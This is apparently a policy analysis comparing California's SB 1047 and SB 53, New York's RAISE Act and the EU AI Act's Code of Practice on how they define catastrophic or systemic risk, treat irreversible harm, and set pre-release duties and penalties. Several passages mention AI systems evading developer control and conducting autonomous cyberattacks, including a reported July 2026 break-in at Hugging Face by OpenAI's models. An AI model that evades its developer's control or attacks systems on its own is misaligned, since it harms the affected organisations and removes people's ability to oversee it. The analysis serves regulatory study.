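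The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups wanted a narrower definition. In July they objected that listing both a single incident and a course of conduct was contradictory and vastly expanded the bill's scope. They suggested excluding blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, publicly available data, contributions that were not material, and cyber threats.

The bill's opponents got about half of what they asked for. A second analysis, dated 11 September and also published as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes made in response to them. By then the harm had to come from a single incident. The bill also excluded lawful federal activity, information that was already public, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. SB 1047 had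 already contained versions of the last two exclusions. Extortion and theft stayed in the definition, as did cyberattacks, but only those without meaningful human oversight.

The September text also excluded lost equity value, meaning a fall in the value of a company's shares. Without this exclusion, a minor incident at a company worth $1 trillion could exceed the money threshold if its shares fell by slightly more than 0.1%. Share prices often recover, so the exclusion removes one of the more reversible kinds of loss, but the committee described it as a concession to opponents and didn't mention reversibility.

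The $1 billion figure stayed the same through all of these changes, but inflation will reduce its real value. At 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $745 million buys now, so the act will gradually cover smaller losses. SB 53's yearly review won't necessarily correct this, because it covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not of catastrophic risk.

### What the numbers stand in for

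SB 53's thresholds equate 50 casualties with $1 billion in property damage, or $20 million per person. The July version implied $10 million. The definition counts a serious injury the same as a death, so neither figure is the legislature's valuation of a life. The two kinds of loss are also counted separately. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore fall below both thresholds, while one that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property would qualify.

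SB 53 uses the same threshold figure for every company. If the threshold existed because some developers can't pay for the harm they cause, it would vary with the developer's assets.

The committee gave a different reason. The September analysis presents the definition of catastrophic risk as a way to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The working group that Newsom convened after his veto had recommended that policymakers take this focus. The analysis points out that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new pathogen.

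This explains the weapons route well, but not the numerical thresholds. A bioweapon attack that would have happened without any AI can kill fifty people, and a model can make a decisive difference to an attack that kills five. The list of routes, the requirement of a material contribution and the exclusion for public information all help to identify marginal risk. The thresholds serve the simpler purpose of keeping ordinary accidents and crimes out of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments.

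The definitions in SB 1047 and SB 53 don't refer to whether anyone can undo the harm or withdraw the model. In SB 53, the word "permanent" appears only in connection with injunctions. SB 1047 came closest with a clause, absent from SB 53, on other harms of "comparable severity". A lawyer could have used it to argue that permanent damage is more severe than repairable damage of the same cost.

The ability to recall a model can still matter indirectly, because SB 53 concerns risk. A catastrophe may be less likely if the developer can block abusive users and withdraw the model than if the same model is available for download, and a careful assessment would take that into account. But this would matter only for harms that are large enough to meet the law's threshold and arise in one of the ways it lists.

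### Information that is already public

Both definitions exclude harm from information that a model gives out if people could find that information elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or a derivative of one. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

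The phrase "substantially similar form" limits when a developer can claim the exclusion. The committee cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots to look for potential pandemic pathogens. Within an hour they had identified four, along with methods for making them and ways to find DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. Many of the facts may have been available in journals or on company websites, but a complete plan is more useful than scattered facts. A developer whose model assembled such a plan would therefore have a weak claim to the exclusion.

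SB 53 and SB 1047 differ on whether the exclusion covers information available from another model. Suppose one developer publishes an open-weight model that provides a working recipe for a toxin, and nobody can recall the copies. A second developer's new model then provides the same recipe. Under SB 53, the second developer can't rely on the first model to claim the exclusion, because the first model is itself a foundation model. Under SB 1047, the second developer could have claimed the exclusion if the first model was too small or cheap to be a covered model and an ordinary person could reasonably get the recipe from it.

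SB 53's rule is stricter than a pure marginal-risk test, since the second model may add little to what people can already do with the first. A good argument for the rule is that if earlier models counted as public sources, one careless release would lower the standard for every later developer, and the published weights would keep it low indefinitely. The recipe may also be much easier to get from the second model, since anyone with a browser can use a hosted chatbot, while running a large downloaded model takes hardware and some skill.

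The argument against it is that the second developer's safeguards will prevent very little harm if nearly everyone who wants the recipe can get it from the older, downloaded model. This objection is stronger for determined experts, who can run that model themselves, than for amateurs, who often can't.

The rule also has a gap. If someone asks the first model for the recipe and posts the answer on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, even though the text came from one. Read literally, SB 53 would then excuse every later model that gave out the same recipe, because the exclusion doesn't depend on where public information originally came from. A court might resist this reading, since the act requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

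Whether information counts as publicly accessible also doesn't depend on whether anyone can still remove it. A recipe on a single website counts while it is posted, even if the host could delete it within the hour, and so does a recipe that ten thousand people have already saved. If lawmakers had classified information by whether it could be recalled, they would have treated these cases differently, because it might still be possible to stop the first recipe from spreading.

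The exclusion covers only information that a model outputs. A developer can't rely on it when a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if the attack uses a publicly known software flaw.

### Three hard cases

Suppose AI systems commit ten thousand separate frauds averaging $200,000 each, for a total of $2 billion. SB 53 lists theft by false pretense, and the total is twice its money threshold. But the harm must come from a single incident, so unrelated frauds wouldn't count. If one unsupervised agent committed all of them as part of a campaign, the state could argue that the campaign was the incident, since the act doesn't define "incident". The developer would reply that legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill, and would probably have the better argument. SB 1047 had no single-incident rule for crimes, so it could have covered the campaign if the agent acted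 with limited human oversight.

The death of someone who follows a chatbot's advice is a permanent harm to an individual, but one death is far below SB 53's threshold and isn't mass casualties on any normal reading of SB 1047. The family would therefore have to rely on an ordinary lawsuit.

The case is harder if the same kind of harm happens to many people. Suppose an unsupervised model steals a million people's genetic records from clinics and publishes them. Nobody can recall the files, and the victims can't change their DNA as they would change a password. Under SB 53, the leak would count as catastrophic only if it involved more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The act counts intangible property, but it is doubtful that lost privacy qualifies, and the clinics would still have their copies of the records. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms might have covered the leak,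 though a developer could have objected that the clause was limited to "public safety and security".

In the third case, an unsupervised model attacks a large cloud-computing company, causing an outage that costs $1.2 billion before engineers restore everything two days later. SB 53 could count this as catastrophic even though nothing is permanently broken, depending on what made up the $1.2 billion. If $400 million of it was a fall in share prices, only $800 million would count, which is below the threshold. It is also uncertain whether lost sales would count. The July wording, "rights in money or property", would have covered them more clearly than "damage to, or loss of, property" does.

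The cause of the outage also matters. If a company's own AI agent had caused it by mistake while an engineer was supervising, SB 53 wouldn't count it, however much it cost, because there would be no cyberattack, listed crime or evasion of control. A repairable outage can therefore be catastrophic under the act if it has the right cause, while the permanent leak of a million people's genetic records may not be. A test based on permanence would count the leak but not the outage.

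### Objections to the thresholds

In the legislative record, industry groups complained mainly that the definition was too vague and too broad. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told the committee in July that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The numerical thresholds were clear, so this criticism applies better to "foreseeable and material" and to the idea of a model evading human control, which the group said needed technical criteria. The group also called a $100 million compute-cost threshold "arbitrary", but that objection was about which developers the bill should cover, not the amount of harm.

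The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had a stronger objection. They pointed out that criminals already use ordinary computers for ransomware attacks, which can cause deaths and large financial losses. A definition that included any large cyberattack would therefore cover dangers that existed before frontier AI. The final text addresses this by counting a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. This leaves the gap described earlier, where a criminal directs the attack but depends on the model's instructions.

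The harm numbers are arguably arbitrary. The committee's discussion doesn't derive either 100 or 50 from evidence, and a risk of 51 deaths isn't very different from a risk of 49. Nearly any numerical limit has this problem, but a number lets a developer and the attorney general agree on what they are looking for, and the alternative in SB 1047 was an undefined phrase. An imprecise threshold also matters less in SB 53, where it mostly determines what companies must assess and disclose, than it would have in SB 1047, where it could have determined whether a company was allowed to release a model.

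The more serious criticism is that the thresholds are too high. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models seems to fit two of SB 53's routes to catastrophic harm, an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But it caused no reported deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in known property damage, so the harm was not catastrophic under the act. If models usually cause small accidents before large ones, a definition limited to large harms may exclude the early warnings.

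A defender of the act can reply that it defines a risk. A small incident may reveal a foreseeable and material risk of a much larger one, and a large developer should then include that risk in its assessments. This is a fair reading of the text, but the developer is the first to judge whether the risk is material, and may have reasons to conclude that the larger disaster is too unlikely.

The other reply is that victims of harms below the threshold can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges, because the duties in both texts add to those in other laws rather than replace them. That may be enough for a stolen payment or a repairable outage. It is less convincing for the genetic records, because court-ordered compensation can't make the information private again.

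### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally separate from California's law, but the final version is much closer to it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace all of it with California's law. She and Bores, the bill's sponsor, then agreed to substitute much of the California text but keep several of New York's provisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final amendment, which aligned some key definitions with California's, on 27 March 2026.

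The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers in both California and New York must publish how they approach thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The shared term suggests that New York has adopted California's general idea of which harms matter, but the two laws may still differ in their numbers and exclusions. To compare those details, a developer has to check New York's 2026 amendment, because the bill that the state's legislature passed in 2025 is no longer the operative text.

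New York's and California's laws differ more clearly in how they are administered. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that will enforce the law and issue rules. California gave its agencies no comparable power to write rules about catastrophic risk.

Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires outside safety auditors. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement by September. Audits can make a developer's assessment more reliable, but they don't change which harms a law covers. An auditor checking compliance with a definition based on deaths and dollar losses has no particular reason to ask whether a smaller harm would be permanent.

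## How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU's AI Act first classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk or not, mainly by its capabilities and its reach, meaning how widely people use it. The provider of a model classified as having systemic risk must then identify the particular systemic risks it poses, so a model can be classified this way before anyone has named a specific danger. California's definitions instead start with an outcome, such as more than 50 casualties in one incident, and cover any frontier model that could contribute to it in a listed way. Unlike California's definitions, the EU's rules mention permanence, but only for the step in which providers identify particular risks.

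### Which models have systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

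This standard rises as newer models become more capable, so a model can lose its high-impact status without changing, even though people could still misuse it exactly as before. The reasoning resembles marginal risk, since an overtaken model adds less to what people can already do. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the definition is recursive because it defines advanced capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do.

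The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, as amended up to 27 July 2026, keeps the compute presumption at 10^25 operations. A model can also qualify as posing systemic risk if there is direct evidence of its capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, quote the criterion on reach, which presumes a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The number of registered end-users is also a criterion, but it has no fixed threshold.

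SB 53 has no such test. It would treat two companies alike if they had the same revenue and trained models with the same amount of computing, even if one model had a hundred business customers and the other had fifty thousand.

None of the Annex XIII criteria concerns permanence. The Act does leave some room to consider whether a model can be recalled, because *Recital 111* allows thresholds to reflect how a provider will place a model on the market. The European Commission could perhaps set a lower compute threshold for open-weight models on this basis, but Article 51 still has one figure for every kind of release. The recital also says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, when the publisher of an open-weight model can no longer retrieve the copies.

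### What makes a risk systemic

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the second step. Appendix 1 names five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, privacy, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Many of these could not meet SB 53's definition, which counts only casualties and property damage.

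The appendix then lists three "essential characteristics" taken directly from Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale. The appendix also lists six "contributing characteristics". The examples in this table are not from the Code.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
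| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with the model's capabilities or appears only at the frontier | Pathogen advice that weaker models get wrong |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | A slanted account of a referendum, repeated to millions |
| High velocity | The harm can arrive faster than measures against it | A self-spreading attack on hospital software |
| Compounding or cascading | The harm can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction | A power cut that stops water pumps |
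| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm leaves lasting changes that are permanent or extraordinarily hard to repair | Publication of a million people's genetic records |
| Asymmetric impact | A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | One person releasing a pathogen |

The fifth characteristic covers changes that "require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate, or are permanently irreversible", so it includes some changes that can be reversed. A cloud outage that engineers fix in two days wouldn't qualify, but a wrecked power station that takes several years to rebuild might. The Code gives no figure for how much effort counts as extraordinary, so the provider has to judge.

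This characteristic describes the harm, not whether anyone can recall the model. The Code puts the factors closest to recallability in a separate list of possible sources of risk, which includes the release strategy and how easily an attacker can remove a model's safeguards or steal the model. A provider could therefore find that an open-weight model has a dangerous release strategy even if the harm the model might cause is repairable.

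High velocity and cascading effects help determine whether a harm can be corrected in time. A provider that needs ten minutes to shut down a hosted model can interrupt a fraud campaign that takes a week, but not an attack that finishes in five minutes. Cascades can also turn a repairable harm into a permanent one. An electricity company might restore power after six hours, but a patient whose ventilator has a two-hour battery could die in the meantime. A provider that assessed only the damage to the grid would miss that death.

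The list has no characteristic for slow, hard-to-notice harm, although such harm can also go uncorrected. Röttger and colleagues worry about chatbots that shift users' beliefs slightly in each conversation, with effects that add up across millions of people. By the time anyone measures the change, the original beliefs may be hard to restore.

### How a provider identifies the risks

Measure 2.1 of the Code turns these lists into a procedure:

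1. The provider compiles a list of risks of the five types that could stem from its model. It draws on evidence such as incidents and near misses involving similar models.
2. It analyses each risk's characteristics, including whether the harm would be difficult to reverse, and the risk's sources.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic.
4. It adds four specified risks, whatever its analysis found.

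The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that providers must always assess these risks and are also expected to look for others.

Irreversibility is one of several contributing characteristics that the provider considers in the second step. The Code doesn't specify how many of these a risk needs or how much weight each should have. The labels suggest that a risk must have all three essential characteristics but need not have any particular contributing one. The provider therefore considers irreversibility only for risks that already have the essential characteristics. A death caused by a chatbot's bad advice is permanent, but an isolated accident of this kind isn't a systemic risk because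 it can't spread at scale.

The drafters considered the same characteristics when they chose the four specified risks, so irreversibility may have influenced that list too. But not all four risks involve harm as permanent as the deaths from a successful bioweapon attack. Engineers can repair the damage from many cyberattacks.

In doubtful cases, providers should interpret the Code's Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of the harm. A provider could reasonably treat a permanent harm as more severe than a repairable one, both at this stage and when it later estimates each risk, but the Code doesn't require this at either stage. One of the Code's sample formats for these estimates is a grid of percentage probabilities against euros of damage, where a permanent loss of €1 billion and an equally likely repairable one would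 occupy the same square.

### An example: trust in elections

Suppose a provider is preparing a hosted model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and worries that the model could cause a large and lasting loss of trust in elections. The law presumes that the model has systemic risk because it is above the compute threshold. If training had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, the provider would have to follow the systemic-risk rules only if the model had high-impact capabilities anyway or the Commission designated it. In both cases, evidence that trust would take decades to recover makes no difference at this stage.

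If a foreign government could use a model to send voters personalised false claims that officials are destroying ballots, the model poses the specified risk of harmful manipulation, which the Code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The provider must assess this risk even if studies show that voters' trust recovers within a month.

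In the second version, the model gives confident but wrong answers about how officials count votes, and many people stop believing the results. This involves no deliberate manipulation, so it probably isn't a "strategic" distortion, and the provider has to consider it under the general procedure. It could be a risk to society as a whole, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from false content.

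The main obstacle is the first essential characteristic, that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If older and weaker models make the same mistakes just as convincingly, the risk doesn't meet this requirement, even if the harm is irreversible. But if people believe the new model because it argues unusually well and is right about nearly everything else, its capabilities arguably create the risk. The errors could also spread at scale if search engines and news apps in several countries use the model.

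The provider might still be undecided. The risk clearly depends on reach and could cascade if losing candidates used the errors to reject the result, but trust might decline slowly, and only after many conversations. If quick corrections had repaired most of the damage in similar cases, the provider could reasonably leave this risk off its list. If distrust had lasted for years despite corrections, the fifth characteristic would be a good reason to include it. The provider would then have to develop scenarios, test the model and decide whether the risk was acceptable.

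In this borderline case, irreversibility changes what the provider has to examine but doesn't by itself prevent release. SB 53 wouldn't count the loss of trust in either version.

### Is the definition too narrow or too speculative?

Carey thinks the concept is too uncertain to guide regulation well. Financial regulators can study how the 2008 crisis spread between institutions, but he calls the systemic risks of general-purpose AI "speculative, diffuse". He also argues that leaving companies to identify the risks will favour dangers they can measure and model technically. He was writing about drafts of the Code, but the concern still applies to the final version. Companies can more easily test whether a model can find software flaws than whether it would permanently reduce trust in elections.

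Uncertainty is a weaker objection when the harm may be irreversible. The best evidence that a harm is permanent usually comes after it has happened, when the evidence can only help prevent future harms. The Code's recital on the precautionary principle supports considering risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. Carey, who isn't arguing against regulation, has a stronger objection about who makes the assessment, because companies have an obvious interest in deciding that a vague, expensive risk isn't systemic.

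Röttger and colleagues argue that the rules should give more weight to a model's reach. A model doesn't need frontier capabilities to have a political or cultural bias, and if enough people use it, the bias can affect a whole society. They concede that reach alone doesn't plausibly cause catastrophes, but they think harms from widely used models are almost certainly happening already. California's single-incident rule would exclude such gradual harm almost by design.

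The Act partly supports them. Recital 111 refers to high-impact capabilities or a significant impact due to reach, and under Recital 110 systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. But Article 3(65) requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the European Commission designated a model largely because of its reach, the provider could argue that the model's biases aren't systemic risks because much weaker models share them. The provider would still have to assess the four specified risks, but not necessarily the harm that prompted the designation.

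The Code's chairs and vice-chairs take a narrower view in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They regard frontier capabilities as the core of the legal definition, and they drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They worry that the compute threshold will soon cover hundreds of models, so they asked the Commission to update it, make the presumption easier to contest and consider measures other than compute. The drafters have the better argument on the wording of Article 3(65), since a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. However, they don't address the practical point that a less advanced model can still do widespread harm.

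*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimated that the threshold covered about 33 models in July 2025, and found this notably different from the drafters' figure. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one provider can have several models.

ALLAI, a Dutch civil-society organisation that took part in the drafting, objects to the compute test for the opposite reason. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that someone fine-tunes to produce manipulative content at scale. The final Code improves on an earlier draft that put fundamental rights in a secondary category, and ALLAI welcomes the change. However, a provider must still assess the four specified risks in every case, but most other risks to fundamental rights only if it first decides that they are systemic.

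ALLAI also rejects the idea that any systemic risk can be "acceptable", and especially that providers should decide which ones are. Taken literally, the first objection would rule out almost any frontier model, because nobody can reduce these risks to zero. The objection to providers deciding is more persuasive, particularly for irreversible harm, because the people who live with the consequences have no part in the decision. CSET points out that providers must set their criteria in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release. But this requirement doesn't give the public any say in how much permanent harm is worth risking.

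In 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code, continued to work on applying it, with the AI Office as chair. At its third meeting, the Taskforce discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and forecast when models might reach more dangerous levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the fourth meeting, on 17 July, covered how information about real-world use could improve systemic risk assessments. This information could help providers notice gradual harms that tests before release are likely to miss, but it will be much harder to collect for open-weight models.

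## What must happen before release and what is left until after

SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU Code all impose some duties on developers before release. They differ on whether a developer must hold back a model it knows to be dangerous, and on the penalty for releasing it anyway.

### The duties in order

| Stage | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, large developers | EU Code, signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Security measures, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol | A published safety framework for the company's frontier models | Brief evaluations at set points in development |
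| Before release | Tests and safeguards; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | A transparency report, at the latest on the day of release | A full risk assessment; no release unless the risk is acceptable; a Model Report |
| After release | Statement of compliance, yearly audit, incident reports | Yearly framework review, incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Monitoring, updated Model Reports, incident reports |
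| After harm | Penalties tied to the cost of training, and damages | Nothing extra | Nothing extra |

SB 1047, a California bill, set the earliest requirements. Before training a model, a developer needed a safety protocol objective enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The protocol also had to explain how the company would test the model, including for dangers that might appear once someone had modified it. The company had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full version on request, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out. There are good reasons to start this early, because a thief can copy a model's weights before release, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation.

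Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace any critical harm back to the model. Tracing would have eased one problem Shavell identified with lawsuits, that victims often can't show where a harm came from.

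SB 1047 banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the ban as applying to developers whose assessments found such a risk. The bill's text is a little stricter, because the ban applied whether or not the developer had found the risk. The ban also covered in-house use. A company could train and evaluate a dangerous model, but it couldn't, for example, use the model to run its customer accounts.

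SB 53 doesn't ban developers from releasing a model that they have found to pose a catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively itself, which is another of the ten. The act doesn't specify what the company should decide. A developer could find a catastrophic risk, summarise the finding in its transparency report and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed that.

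Smaller frontier developers have to include only seven items in the transparency report, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no time to object before release.

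### The acceptance test in the Code

Under Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This goes further in one respect than SB 1047's ban, which let developers continue training.

The signatory writes its own criteria, but they must meet the requirements in Measure 4.1. For each of the four specified risks, which include weapons and cyberattacks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above what the model has reached. For example, one tier might be helping a biology student grow a harmless bacterium, and the next might be helping the same student make a known pathogen. The signatory must also describe in advance, in general terms, what safeguards each tier would require.

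The signatory must then add a safety margin to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. If a provider regards a 40% score on a weapons test as the limit, but suspects that better prompting could raise any score by ten points, it should treat 30% as the limit. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but gives no figure. A provider could sensibly choose a wider margin for harm that nobody can undo, though the Code doesn't specifically call for one.

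If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the signatory must restrict the model or keep it off the market as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. One of the Code's examples of a safeguard is releasing a model in stages, for instance by not offering the weights for download at first. This was the best option in the earlier example about the value of waiting.

The Model Report explains the decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify accepting the risks, state the size of the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each, so that the AI Office can examine the model's outputs instead of relying on a score.

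The signatory must confirm its general framework at least two weeks before release, but it can deliver the Model Report on release day, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve it. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, with an interim version covering the reasons for going ahead. An official who disagrees with those reasons might therefore first read them when the model is already available.

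The public sees less of this material than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, whereas SB 53 requires publication in every case but allows redactions. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of noticing a weak assessment under California's law, although the EU gives its regulator much more evidence for judging one than California does.

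SB 1047, unlike the Code, would have let a court directly overrule the developer on whether a risk was unreasonable. A signatory to the Code judges whether a risk is acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, and the Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to challenge that judgment.

### How the state could have enforced SB 1047

Section 22606 of SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation, but the main civil penalty was available only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or amounted to an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The harm didn't have to be a critical harm, so an injury to one person would have been enough. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later one.

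The attorney general could have sought an injunction without meeting that condition. If a developer had started training without a safety protocol and nothing had gone wrong, the attorney general couldn't have collected this penalty, but could have asked a court to order the developer to write one. The attorney general could also have asked a court, before anyone was hurt, to block a release that posed an unreasonable risk.

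To block a dangerous release, the state would have needed to learn of the danger in time. A developer didn't have to submit its first statement of compliance until 30 days after release, and audits were annual. The attorney general could have demanded the full safety protocol earlier, and employees could have reported their concerns, but the bill didn't guarantee that the state would see the test results before the public got the model. An injunction after release could still have stopped a hosted model, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

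The bill's earlier version allowed much more enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, objected to this in a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The letter said the state could sue for large penalties even if no harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, then found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

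Anthropic proposed what it called deterrence:

1. Companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a safety protocol, but could decide what to put in it.
2. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. If a catastrophe happened and weaknesses in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

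The third point was the core of the plan. Anthropic accepted that a court shouldn't hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan one, so the developer should have to investigate such uses and take reasonable steps against them.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one for waiting until after a catastrophe. Assigning liability clearly doesn't solve Shavell's problem of companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, and Anthropic's proposal didn't include the compulsory insurance that Weil recommends. The proposal also didn't distinguish repairable catastrophes from irreparable ones. The letter described only one loss as irreversible, the deletion of a model's weights, which the bill then allowed as a remedy.

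The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the proposal in August, when Wiener amended the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. They removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave some of its functions to an existing state agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause critical harm, which was close to a promise about the result. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only after actual harm or when a threat was imminent. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains this limit as a response to concerns about "premature enforcement". The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) notes that the amendments also removed criminal penalties.

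Anthropic got about half of what it wanted. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach". It was also uneasy about the auditors. A state agency would write binding rules for them, and they would check compliance with every part of the bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care.

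The final text kept one of Anthropic's main ideas. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A company with an unusually weak protocol would therefore have been easier to sue after an accident. SB 53 resembles the first two parts of the July proposal in that developers write their own frameworks and are banned from making false statements, but it has no equivalent of the third part.

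### A dangerous model under each law

Suppose a developer with worldwide revenue of $600 million trains a hosted model with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost $200 million. Its testers find that the model gives serious help with making a chemical weapon and that users can easily defeat its safeguards, but the company releases it anyway.

Under SB 1047, the release would almost certainly be illegal, since the company knew of the danger and had no effective safeguard. If someone had been harmed or the threat was imminent, the penalty could be up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one. The state could argue that the threat was imminent because anyone could get the instructions that day, while the developer could reply that making the weapon would take months. The attorney general could seek an injunction without winning that argument.

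Under SB 53, whether a company may release a model like this without effective safeguards depends on the company's own written framework. If the framework rules out the release, a company that goes ahead has broken its own rules and could pay a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework allows the release and the company describes its test results honestly, the release itself may not break any rule. Hiding the results would be a violation whatever the framework said.

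In the EU, weapons assistance is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. If a provider wanted to call this risk acceptable after its own testers had beaten the safeguards, it would have to justify that to the AI Office, with a safety margin. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). For this company, 3% is $18 million, which is the higher figure unless a euro costs more than $1.20.

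| Law | Maximum penalty | Time the company needs to earn it | Must there be harm or an imminent threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | $20 million | 12 days | Yes |
| SB 1047, later violation | $60 million | 37 days | Yes |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 15 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | $18 million | 11 days | No |

A company might commit several violations of SB 53 at once, for example by failing to follow its framework, publishing a defective report and making a false statement. The act doesn't explain how to count them, but it would take 20 violations of SB 53 to reach the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047.

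The differences between the maximum penalties grow with the size of the company. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue that had spent $2 billion on computing power, the maximum would be $200 million for a first violation of SB 1047 and $1.5 billion in the EU. Under SB 53 it would still be $1 million. A developer with $400 million in revenue would owe no civil penalty under SB 53.

None of these penalty formulas depends on whether the damage is permanent or whether the developer can withdraw the model. SB 53 comes closest, because its penalty varies with the "severity of the violation", and a court might regard an unrecallable release as more severe. But the difference could not exceed $1 million per violation.

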